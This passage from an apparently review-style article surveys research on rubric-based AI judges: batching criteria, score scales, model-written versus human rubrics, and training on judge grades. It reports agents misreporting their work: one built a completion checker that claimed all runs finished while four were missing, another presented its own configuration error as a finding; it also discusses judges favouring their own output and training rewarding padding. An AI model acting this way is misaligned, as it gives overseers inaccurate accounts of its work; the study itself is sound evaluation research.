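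| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% → 87.4% | 77.4% → 91.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% → 90.3% | 76.8% → 90.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% → 88.1% | 72.0% → 88.0% |

Small differences between judging criteria separately and together add up over a list. Before training, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every criterion both ways for only 36% of the HealthBench conversations. The order of the criteria also affects the verdicts, as does including irrelevant criteria from other conversations. On ResearchQA, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

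This is not random noise, since each judge agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Voting over repeated runs of one list would therefore do little to remove it. Reasoning at length before answering does not solve the problem either. Qwen3-14B's agreement on ResearchQA was 76.8% in its ordinary mode and 76.5% in its thinking mode.

The training uses the judge's own separate verdicts as a guide:

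1. The judge analyses and grades a whole list of criteria.
2. A slowly updated copy of the judge processes each piece of this analysis with only the relevant criterion in the prompt, and calculates how likely each word would be.
3. Training moves the judge's word probabilities under the full list closer to the copy's.
4. A second part of the training objective preserves the format of the verdicts.

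This training requires no human labels, and the improvement carries over to other tasks. Training Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA raised its agreement on a general instruction-following test from 72.2% to 82.0%. The trained judges write longer analyses, which offsets part of the saving from batching. Qwen3-8B's average output on HealthBench, for example, grew from 405 to 611 tokens. The improvement was also smaller in thinking mode, where the separate analyses are harder to extract.

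The method assumes that a judge's separate verdicts are better than its joint ones, which is not always true. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1, a stronger model, on 72.9% of verdicts when it judged the criteria separately and 77.3% when it judged them together. Training made Qwen3-8B more consistent but reduced its agreement with GPT-4.1 on joint verdicts to 73.1%. Seeing the other criteria may sometimes help a judge, for example by showing that another item already covers a particular fault.

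### Do stronger judges lose less from batching?

Judging criteria one at a time sometimes improves accuracy, but the evidence doesn't show a general rule. The clearest result in its favour comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had two judges grade the same answers both ways. Judging the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made the smaller judge more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those early or in the middle of the list, while the larger judge changed much less. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people.

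Other comparisons point in different directions. Below, a positive interaction means that the weaker judge lost more from batching.

| Test | Weaker judge's loss | Stronger judge's loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricEval, hard subset, with reasoning | Qwen2.5-32B: 5.2 | GPT-4.1: 4.2 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench, compared with GPT-4.1's verdicts | Qwen3-8B: −4.4 | Qwen3-32B: 1.5 | −5.9 |
| Research reports, 4 criteria per call | GLM-5.1: 1.1 | Kimi K2.6: 1.1 | 0.0 |
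| Coding records, 4 criteria per call | GLM-5.1: 23.0 | Kimi K2.6: 31.3 | −8.3 |

GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 are close in ability, so the last two rows are a weak test of the interaction. They are better evidence about the effect of the kind of work, because the same two judges lost about one point on reports and more than 20 on coding records. That difference is far larger than any between the stronger and weaker judges in the table.

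The type of verdict may also matter. In the interference experiments, larger Qwen models were steadier on yes-or-no criteria, but the largest of the three was the least steady on scored ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested three newer judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) against human labels. Their main conclusions were the same whether the judges received the criteria separately or the whole rubric at once. Most of the graded texts were short, such as essays, chat replies and dialogue turns, so giving current judges the whole rubric at once may be safe for similar texts.

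These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether a better judge can manage with fewer, larger decisions. The judge still returns a verdict for every criterion, though, whereas in *PaperBench*'s pruning experiment it gave one score to a whole branch. But a judge that cannot check four criteria accurately in one call is unlikely to do better by combining them into a single score. Batching also did the most harm on coding records, which are the closest of these materials to what *PaperBench* grades.

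### Pass/fail or a graded scale?

The number of score levels matters most when the judge gives a single verdict on the whole work. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) studied this with 435 proofs that language models wrote for competition problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that a language model drafted from the official solution.

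A pass/fail verdict can hide partial progress. Ma and colleagues describe a proof for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that made substantial correct progress but contained a small arithmetic slip. The experts gave it 6 out of 7, as did a judge using the seven-point scale. A pass/fail judge gave it zero because of an incorrect inequality and a false intermediate claim. That verdict is defensible if only a flawless proof counts, but it doesn't distinguish this proof from a blank page.

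A judge that gives graded scores is better at picking the best of several proofs than one that only passes or fails them. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs and a judge chose the one it scored highest. Experts gave the chosen proofs an average score of 4.14 when the judge was ProofGrader, the best grader that Ma and colleagues built, and 2.48 when it was a simple pass/fail judge. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. The extra score levels explain only part of the gap between the two judges, because ProofGrader also had the official solution and marking scheme and took the median of five runs. But pass/fail judges did much worse than graded ones even when they had the official solution, because they could not rank the proofs they passed.

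Yes-or-no criteria can still produce a graded total, since seven criteria worth one point each give a total from 0 to 7. Zhang and colleagues compared yes-or-no verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 on every criterion and found no consistent gain in accuracy from the longer scale. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with the longer scale in all four of its settings. The 0-to-10 scores did produce fewer ties between answers, so they are useful for ranking even when they are no more accurate.

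Ma and colleagues also varied both the judge and the written guidance, so their results are directly relevant to how much detail a stronger judge needs. The table shows each judge's average error in points on the seven-point scale.

| Judge | General instructions only | With marking scheme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.23 | 0.68 |
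| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 1.83 | 1.17 |

The three judges that did worst without the scheme gained most from it, as the remark in *PaperBench* would suggest, though they also had more room to improve. But even the best judges benefited from the scheme, and DeepSeek-R1 with it was more accurate than o3 or GPT-5 without it. The scheme helped partly because the experts had used it too, so the judge could see how they divided the points. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its accuracy fell.

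Dividing the grading into stages also helped weaker judges more. In one version, the judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then gave a score in a second call. This reduced o4-mini's error from 1.37 to 1.25 and DeepSeek-R1's from 1.36 to 1.30, but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07, though these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in each measurement. The effect of the instructions followed a similar pattern, with o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro grading better when they had to follow the scheme strictly, and o3 grading better when it could give equivalent credit for a different valid approach.

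### Checklists for scoring and for comparison

A checklist seems to help less when the judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one. Pu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Anything*, tested five judges on tasks that involve text, images, video and audio. The judges either scored an answer from 1 to 5 or chose the better of two, with ties allowed. They worked with no criteria, with six general criteria such as relevance and creativity, or with a checklist for the particular task. The table shows how often they matched human judgements on tasks with text answers, first without criteria and then with the checklist.

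| Judge | Scoring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% → 42.0% | 61.2% → 60.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% → 54.6% | 60.5% → 70.6% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 33.5% → 43.5% | 58.1% → 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.2% → 40.3% | 58.1% → 53.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 35.8% → 39.5% | 57.5% → 56.2% |

The checklist improved scoring for all five judges but improved comparison for only two. On tasks where the answer was an image, video or sound, GPT-4o's comparison accuracy fell from 52.6% to 30.3% with the checklist. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained the most in the table, but it had also drafted the checklists from which people chose the final items, so its own wording may have been easier for it to apply.

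Pu and colleagues suggest that some criteria did not fit the task, such as coherence, which means little for a sound effect. When two sound effects seemed equal on such criteria, the judges often called a tie, whereas people chose the one they preferred overall. A checklist could also mislead a judge scoring a single answer. One task asked for a picture of a gun, and its checklist included an item about harmful content. Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the gun itself as harmful and scored the picture too low.

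## Can a model write the detailed criteria itself?

A capable model can write a detailed rubric quickly, but its criteria are still much less useful than human-written ones. In the most direct comparison, judges picked the better of two answers 22 to 28 percentage points more often with human criteria than with their own. Showing the model sample answers before it writes helps a lot, and refining its criteria helps further, but neither has closed the gap.

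### Writing the rubric once

A strong model can write the rubric once, and a cheaper judge can then apply it to every answer. This is a middle option between having an expert specify everything and having the judge work out the standard as it grades. Lin's Any-to-Bench works this way for exams, although its strong model mostly extracts criteria that the examiners have already published.

A model that writes the rubric before grading still decides what matters, but people can inspect its criteria before they are used. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *GenRubric* that a judge that makes up criteria while grading may not hold every answer to the same ones. It could penalise one reply about labour for leaving out the umbilical cord and overlook the same omission in the next. If the rubric is written first, a midwife can notice that the cord is missing and add it before grading starts.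 The corrected rubric then applies to every answer, along with any mistakes the midwife missed.

### Human and model criteria with the same judge

In *RubricBench* (March 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested how good model-written criteria are. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one, and kept only pairs that are hard to judge. In many of them, the worse answer is much longer, better formatted or more confident.

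Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria. Each judge then compared the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often each judge chose the same answer as people did.

| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | Human minus own | No rubric |
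|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |

Zhang and colleagues put the gap at about 27 points, but it would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Without a rubric, two judges did worse than chance on these pairs, which suggests that the attractive but worse answers misled them.

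The judges that did worst without a rubric gained the most from a human-written one. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 46 points and Gemini 3 Pro gained 25. This fits the remark in *PaperBench*, although the weaker judges also had more room to improve. Even Gemini 3 Pro needed human criteria to get far above 60%, and writing its own rubric added only 3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also had two people grade 100 of the pairs, using either the human rubrics or ones written by Gemini.

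| Grader | Gemini's rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 92% |
| Gemini | 54% | 83% |

Changing the rubric shifted the result by about 30 points whether Gemini or a person did the grading, while replacing Gemini with a person shifted it by only 7 to 9 points. So a model can be fairly good at applying a standard even if it could not have written it.

The judge made some mistakes even with human-written criteria. In one case, it noted that an answer lacked the complete code a criterion required, but still preferred that answer for its clearer explanation. It could do this because it chose the winner itself after going through the checklist. A fixed rule that gave enough weight to the required code would have prevented this mistake.

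### What models leave out

The criteria a model misses often concern cases where a good answer should not do exactly what the user asked. One user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human-written criteria require the answer to ask for the rate. The model's criteria only check the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

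Another user wants a Java program that converts any SQL database query to MongoDB. The human rubric requires the answer to say that covering every case is unrealistic and then handle a clearly defined subset. The model's rubric instead requires full coverage and the use of particular software libraries that the user never mentioned.

Model-written criteria do worst on requests that a model should refuse, because the model often writes criteria that reward fulfilling them. Whoever writes the criteria has to recognize that a good answer to such a request won't do what it literally asks. On safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer 25.3% of the time with its own criteria and 91.3% of the time with human-written ones.

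Zhang and colleagues also matched the criteria from five rubric-writing methods against the human ones. The best method found 53.8% of the human criteria, with the help of broad headings that people had supplied. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", but some may be sensible. If a method writes 15 criteria for a question that has five human ones, most of its list may go unmatched even if it finds all five, so the omissions are more worrying than the extra criteria.

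Generating more criteria did not recover the missing ones. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics for each question instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% however many it sampled. Asking the models to revise their rubrics made almost no difference either. With two randomly chosen human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%. A model that overlooks the missing interest rate in its first rubric will probably overlook it in the next 31 too, so the extra criteria add detail about things it had already noticed.

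### Dividing, filtering and weighting

A month before *RubricBench*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had proposed a more systematic way to improve model-written criteria. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, has five steps:

1. A model reads the question and eight sample answers, then drafts criteria.
2. If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, the model treats it as too broad and writes two narrower ones.
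3. A filter discards any criterion that favours answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from a stronger one, GPT-4o. Another filter removes criteria that largely repeat or contradict others.
4. The model repeats the dividing and filtering until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A formula gives the remaining criteria weights, so that closely related ones don't count as fully separate evidence.

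On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, this increased the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20.

Shen and colleagues justify the method with an upper limit on how often a rubric picks the wrong answer. Suppose *m* equally weighted criteria each favour the better answer by an average of μ, with random error σ and a correlation of ρ between their errors. Then:

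chance of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

As in the earlier model of judge error, correlated criteria add less information than independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, going from 7 criteria to 20 is like going from 4.4 independent criteria to 6.9. The limit also assumes that every criterion favours the better answer on average, which is why the method is designed to remove those that don't.

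The weights depend only on how the criteria's scores vary together, so the evaluator can estimate them without human labels. Suppose two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.9, the third is unrelated to them, and all three scores vary equally. Equal weights would give the pair 67% of the total weight, while the formula gives it 59%. The pair still counts for more than the third criterion, so the formula only partly corrects the double counting.

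The next table shows accuracy on JudgeBench and on PPE, a set of 10,200 choices that people made between chatbots' answers. The same model wrote the criteria and judged the answers.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
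| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Divided and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Divided and filtered, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Criteria written from the question alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. On *RubricBench*, judges did slightly better with their own criteria than without any. One possible reason is that the *RubricBench* judges still made the final choice and could ignore a bad criterion, whereas in the JudgeBench test the answer with the higher total score won. Ties may also have lowered the JudgeBench accuracy.

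The sample answers contributed most. They added 23.9 points for GPT-4o on JudgeBench and 9 to 15 points in the other three columns. Dividing and filtering together added 2 to 7 points, and the adjusted weights added another 3 or 4. Shen and colleagues did not test dividing and filtering separately, so we don't know which mattered more. The later steps were still necessary, because in three of the four columns the criteria based on sample answers did worse than no rubric until the model refined them.

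The result also depends on whose sample answers the model is given. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the full method reached 73.3% with answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% with Gemini's alone and 62.3% with GPT-4o's alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the stronger model, so its answers probably gave GPT-4o knowledge it lacked, even though the prompt prohibits criteria that answer the question directly. Part of the improvement may therefore have the same cause as in Lin's exam study, where most of the improvement came from the official answer.

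Dividing criteria can also go too far. One user in the PPE set asks for the shortest possible email to sell a service that speeds up online shops' websites. The first draft of the rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical jargon. After refinement, it had 30, which together required case studies, statistics, a metaphor, the steps of the process and details of the technology, such as caching. No short email could meet them all. A vague criterion about concise language had replaced the word limit, and two criteria about search rankings were nearly identical despite the filter.

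The filter for misaligned criteria also has a weakness, because it relies on the stronger model's answers being better. Shen and colleagues warn that they may not be when people want caution, brevity or a refusal, and recommend turning the filter off in such cases. *RubricBench* found some of the most serious omissions in these cases.

### Building criteria from stronger answers

Another method starts with general criteria and makes them progressively more demanding. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it to write rubrics for about 110,000 questions. Several models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, first draft criteria from the question, a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. The method then merges their drafts, because each model may miss different things. Finally, a model reads two very good answers and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional.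 For example, a criterion that requires code to be correct might become one that requires it to handle unusual inputs efficiently. The rubrics for medical and writing questions have more than 30 criteria on average.

Li and colleagues tested each stage by training a model on the resulting grades and measuring how well it answered medical questions.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
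|---|---|---|
| Simple draft by GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a reference answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With drafts from several models merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The principles and reference answer helped most on HealthBench, and the harder criteria helped most on LLMEval-Med. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria, so the model learned something physicians value. But better training results don't show that the rubrics contain the criteria people would have chosen.

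Li and colleagues also tested how well judges of different sizes could apply the criteria. On 940 of the criteria, a judge with 7 billion parameters agreed with people at a kappa of 0.58, and one with 30 billion at 0.74. Judges with 120 and 235 billion parameters did little better, and no judge scored above 0.80. Once a strong model has written the criteria, a medium-sized one may be enough to apply them.

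### Criteria from expert reports

If models struggle to decide what matters, they can instead look for what experts usually include. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) did this with 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions. Language models extracted the questions each report tries to answer, grouped reports of the same type, and merged questions that recurred across them. *RubricAtlas* generally dropped questions that appeared in fewer than three reports and turned the rest into yes-or-no checks that don't mention any particular company or date. The result covers 99 types of research, with 921 questions and 8,160 checks.

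For oil and gas producers, one question is what gives a company an advantage over similar firms and whether that advantage can last. Fourteen of the 21 reports of this type address it. The checks include whether the report names comparable companies and gives comparable figures for them; an industry average is not enough.

A single report typically covered only 54% of the questions for its type, while ten reports together covered 96%. A rubric based on one expert's work may therefore leave out much of what other experts would include. It can also change how AI systems rank. Wang and colleagues used the checks to rank ten AI research agents, then ranked them again using only the questions found in one report of each type. The new ranking had an average Kendall's tau of 0.69 with the original, compared with 0.78 when the same number of questions was chosen at random.

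The specific checks also made grading more reliable. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, agreed with a kappa of 0.71 on them. On ten general rules about faulty arguments, the median kappa was 0.16, although the judges' settings also differed between the two tasks. The first author, a finance student, graded 300 checks without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with one judge at a kappa of 0.49 and with the other at 0.43. That sample overrepresented cases where the judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher.

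These criteria cover what experts often do, which isn't always what matters most. They also check only whether an analysis is present, not whether it is right. Wang and colleagues did not compare them with criteria a model wrote without the reports, so we can't tell how much the reports helped.

### Is the gap narrowing?

There is little sign that the gap between human and model-written criteria narrowed during 2026, but these studies compared human criteria only with those written by models from around the start of the year or earlier.

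Among those models, the stronger ones tended to write better criteria. Chen and colleagues had models write rubrics for 700 questions in health, finance, law and general research. They used each rubric to rank eight answers and compared the result with the ranking from an expert's rubric. The table shows some of the results.

| Rubric writer | Rank correlation with expert rubric | Average length in tokens |
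|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.15 | 190 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 299 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 511 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 647 |
| GenRubric-4B | 0.43 | 1,199 |
| GenRubric-14B | 0.46 | 1,266 |

Chen and colleagues trained the two small GenRubric models to write rubrics. For each question, the model wrote several rubrics, and another model wrote an answer to satisfy each one. A rubric earned a higher reward if its answer also scored well under the other rubrics. After this training, a model with four billion parameters did about as well as GPT-5.2. Models therefore seem able to learn to write criteria without becoming much larger. However, the better rubrics were also longer, and some of their advantage may come from producing fewer ties.

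Even GPT-5.2's rubrics ranked only 58% of pairs the same way the experts' rubrics did. A perfect match isn't a realistic target, since two experts would probably write different rubrics for the same question.

Better methods have brought modest gains. *Rubricon*, published in October, starts with five drafts by GPT-5.1 and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for gaps, most productively by having a model write bad answers that the current rubric might accept. A reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric lists the faults in these answers, and the model turns any that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. After two rounds, the average rank correlation with expert rubrics rose from 0.36 to 0.43, compared with 0.39 for Recursive Rubric Decomposition.

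On the *RubricBench* pairs, *Rubricon* reached 59.8% and Recursive Rubric Decomposition 58.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures leave out pairs with nearly equal scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, they are close to the 60.4% that Gemini 3 Pro reached in March with its own criteria, and far below the 82.5% it reached with human-written ones.

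Other work from October describes similar problems. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of a model leaving out an essential criterion, or wording it so loosely that an incorrect answer passes. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), a study of short-answer grading, replacing human rubrics with model-written ones sometimes made grading less accurate. The researchers suggest this happened because the model lacked information about what the teacher was trying to test.

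Giving the model human material to work from may help. Dhole and Agichtein supply expert rubrics for similar questions as examples. *Rubricon* recommends that experts review every generated rubric, which it expects to take far less time than writing one from scratch.

However, a reviewer who checks only the listed criteria can overlook missing ones, just as the judge never looked for the second date in the answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge. It may be safer for the expert to write down the few most important requirements before seeing the model's draft. On *RubricBench*, just two human criteria were more useful than a whole rubric written by a model.

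## What do detailed criteria miss, and what changes when systems are trained on the grades?

Detailed criteria often miss faults in how the parts of a piece of work fit together, because each criterion checks only one part. A judge without detailed criteria can consider the whole, but its grades then depend on its own preferences, and models tend to favour their own work. Both problems matter more when developers train a system on the grades, because the system learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

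### Consistent verdicts, missed criticisms

*Into the Unknown* had two judges grade the same 52 follow-up papers four times each. The table shows how often all four runs gave the same result.

| Result | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria about the research | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Criteria about integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Overall grade of the paper | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Requiring all four runs to match is a strict test. If each run had the same independent chance of differing from the judge's usual verdict, that chance would be only about 3% even at the lowest figure for the criteria, 87.6%.

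Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual criteria but much less consistent on the overall grade, because one changed verdict can decide whether a paper passes. Claude's changes seem to have been more often on decisive criteria, while GPT-6 Astra's seem to have been on papers that had already failed for other reasons.

The scientists' criticisms of the agents' papers help show whether these consistent verdicts were also correct. Each scientist read three anonymous follow-ups and said whether each achieved its goal, what weaknesses a reviewer would point out, and whether it came near the original in quality and impact. The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms and compared them with GPT-6 Astra's verdicts. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

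| Question | Criticisms | No matching criterion | Judge disagreed | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved its goal | 41 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Weaknesses for a reviewer | 133 | 8 | 21 | 104 |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 18 | 20 | 35 |

On quality and impact, the judge reproduced fewer than half of the experts' criticisms. Adding criteria could help with the 18 missed criticisms that no criterion covered, but for another 20, the judge had a relevant criterion and reached a different verdict from the experts. These figures also don't measure how often the judge finds fault without reason, because a judge that failed every paper on every criterion would have agreed with all the criticisms.

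### A paper that cites the right work for no reason

One of these disagreements is about a follow-up to a paper on SNAP, a method for predicting the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. SNAP describes each atom's surroundings with a list of numbers, called a descriptor. The agent had to replace SNAP's hand-designed descriptor with one learned from data, and it presented a method called SLIM. The expert objected that the follow-up summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method.

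Two criteria dealt with this, one on whether published literature supported the method's motivation and the other on how substantively the paper engaged with that literature. The judge rated the paper high on both, with high confidence, and cited passages comparing SLIM with SNAP and several other methods. The expert disputed only that these comparisons explained why SLIM was designed the way it was.

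Suppose a paper says that method A is fast, method B is accurate and method C works for many materials, then introduces method D. All three statements may be true and properly cited, but the reader doesn't learn why D is designed the way it is. A better paper might say that A fails near surfaces for a particular reason, and that D changes the part responsible. Both papers discuss the literature, so both would pass a criterion that requires only discussion.

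A scientist reviewed the SNAP rubric before grading began and edited what appears to be the first of these criteria. The edit widened the range of literature that counted, from work on descriptors to physics, chemistry and applied mathematics, but did not require the literature to explain the design. People may not notice such a gap until they read a paper that meets the wording of the criterion but not its intent.

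A more exact criterion might have caught this paper by requiring it to name, for each main design choice, a problem in earlier work and explain how the choice addresses it. But the judge would still have to decide whether the explanation was good. An agent that knew the criterion could also attach a problem to each choice after the fact, and agents in *Into the Unknown* do see all the conditions in advance.

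Another expert wrote that the papers "do not take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings". The benchmark's creators think that no criterion could capture this well. A rubric could require an outline, a summary of each result and a link between sections, but a paper could contain all three and still be hard to follow. Clinical checklists similarly failed to cover some of the skills of experienced doctors.

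The SNAP rubric included a question about whether the paper's structure and prose were of journal quality, which leaves the standard almost entirely to the judge. The scientist who reviewed the rubric added a question about whether the figures were readable and properly labelled. That question is much easier to answer consistently, but it covers a much smaller part of good writing.

A checklist can also miss an omission if it is built from the work it is supposed to check. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments left out all four at one setting. The agent then built its completion checker from the program's list of experiments instead of from the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, and it would never have detected the four missing runs, however many times it was run.

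### When the judge's taste fills the gap

An evaluator could respond to these gaps by writing a less detailed rubric and asking the judge for an overall assessment. The judge might then detect that a paper doesn't explain its design, but it might also favor the paper for being longer or resembling the judge's own output.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to an employee. But according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the organisation would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. They add that the models may have met mostly the easier items, such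 as suggesting a promising research direction, while failing to turn it into an experiment someone could run.

In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Its report could have passed a rubric that checked only for a clear finding supported by figures. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. An Epoch designer given the same assignment made a simple one.

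A second round in November used newer models, and Epoch's staff graded the work by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

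This preference is a serious problem for open-ended grading. A model that crowds a chart because it assumes more information is better may also choose the crowded chart when it acts as judge. Requiring the chart to make one main point would at least give the judge a reason to choose differently. Some of the disagreement may come from Epoch's house style, since its staff both set and applied the standard, but the faulty experiment was wrong by any standard.

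A stronger judge may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the models' bias towards their own work and sometimes increased it. A judge can get better at checking code or chemistry without becoming fairer about style. Using a judge from a different model family than the system being graded should reduce the bias, but many models may share some preferences.

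### Why training makes repeated mistakes worse

Developers increasingly use rubric scores to train models as well as to compare them. The model writes several answers to each question, the judge grades them, and training makes answers like the best-scoring ones more likely. The judge's mistakes therefore also affect how the model learns to answer.

Random grading errors do less harm than errors that consistently favor one kind of answer. Suppose clear answers deserve 0.60 of full marks and padded ones 0.55. If the judge's errors are random, a padded answer will sometimes win, but over thousands of comparisons the clear answers will still average 0.05 higher, and the model being trained will learn to write clearly. If the judge instead adds 0.10 to every padded answer, those answers will average 0.65 and the model will learn to pad.

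The second judge could easily be more reliable, since it makes the same mistake every time. This may help explain why a small judge in the *EvoLM* experiment, despite its low accuracy, trained a model about as well as a much larger judge did. It also means that an error that looks minor in grading ordinary work can become common after training. If only 2% of answers are padded before training, the judge's bias toward padding affects few grades at that stage, but it may affect most of them afterward.

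In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training, each starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model. IFEval tests whether a model follows format instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. ArenaHard compares the quality of answers to difficult and creative requests. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| What training rewarded | IFEval | ArenaHard, difficult | ArenaHard, creative |
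|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 84.0 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Format rules that a program can check | 89.4 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| One overall score from a reward model | 78.7 | 25.8 | 21.4 |
| The same score, with a penalty for length | 79.6 | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 80.4 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics for rewritten questions | 82.3 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

The second row shows what can happen with a fixed list. The model got better at following format rules, but its answers to difficult and creative requests got worse. The rules were precise and a program checked them, so the grading had hardly any errors, but the rules didn't measure most of what makes an answer good.

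The reward model in the next row is separate and gives each answer one overall score. It is the experiment's closest equivalent to an open-ended judge, although it isn't a language model with written instructions. The answers quickly outgrew the benchmarks' length limits, which probably explains much of the collapse on ArenaHard. A length penalty repaired the score on difficult requests, but the creative writing score stayed well below where it started.

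### Criteria that contain the answer

Rubric training with the original questions left the model slightly worse than before on all three measures in the table. Zhang and colleagues blame the questions. A request such as "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for any list to cover, so the criteria become vague and judges apply them inconsistently.

Simply narrowing the questions caused a different problem, because the model that rewrote them often referred to a guideline or glossary that did not exist. The criteria then tested whether the answer refused to discuss the invented document, and every answer failed. In this kind of training, the model learns only from score differences between answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when they all get the same score.

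*QUBRIC* rewrites the questions more carefully:

1. Four stronger models answer the original question, and the method extracts the main points from their answers.
2. A model writes a realistic scenario in which one or two of these points are the correct answer.
3. Another check discards scenarios that give the answer away or contradict themselves.
4. A model compares a strong answer with one from the model in training, and turns what the weaker answer lacks into criteria.
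5. A filter keeps only questions on which the starting model passes between 20% and 50% of the time.

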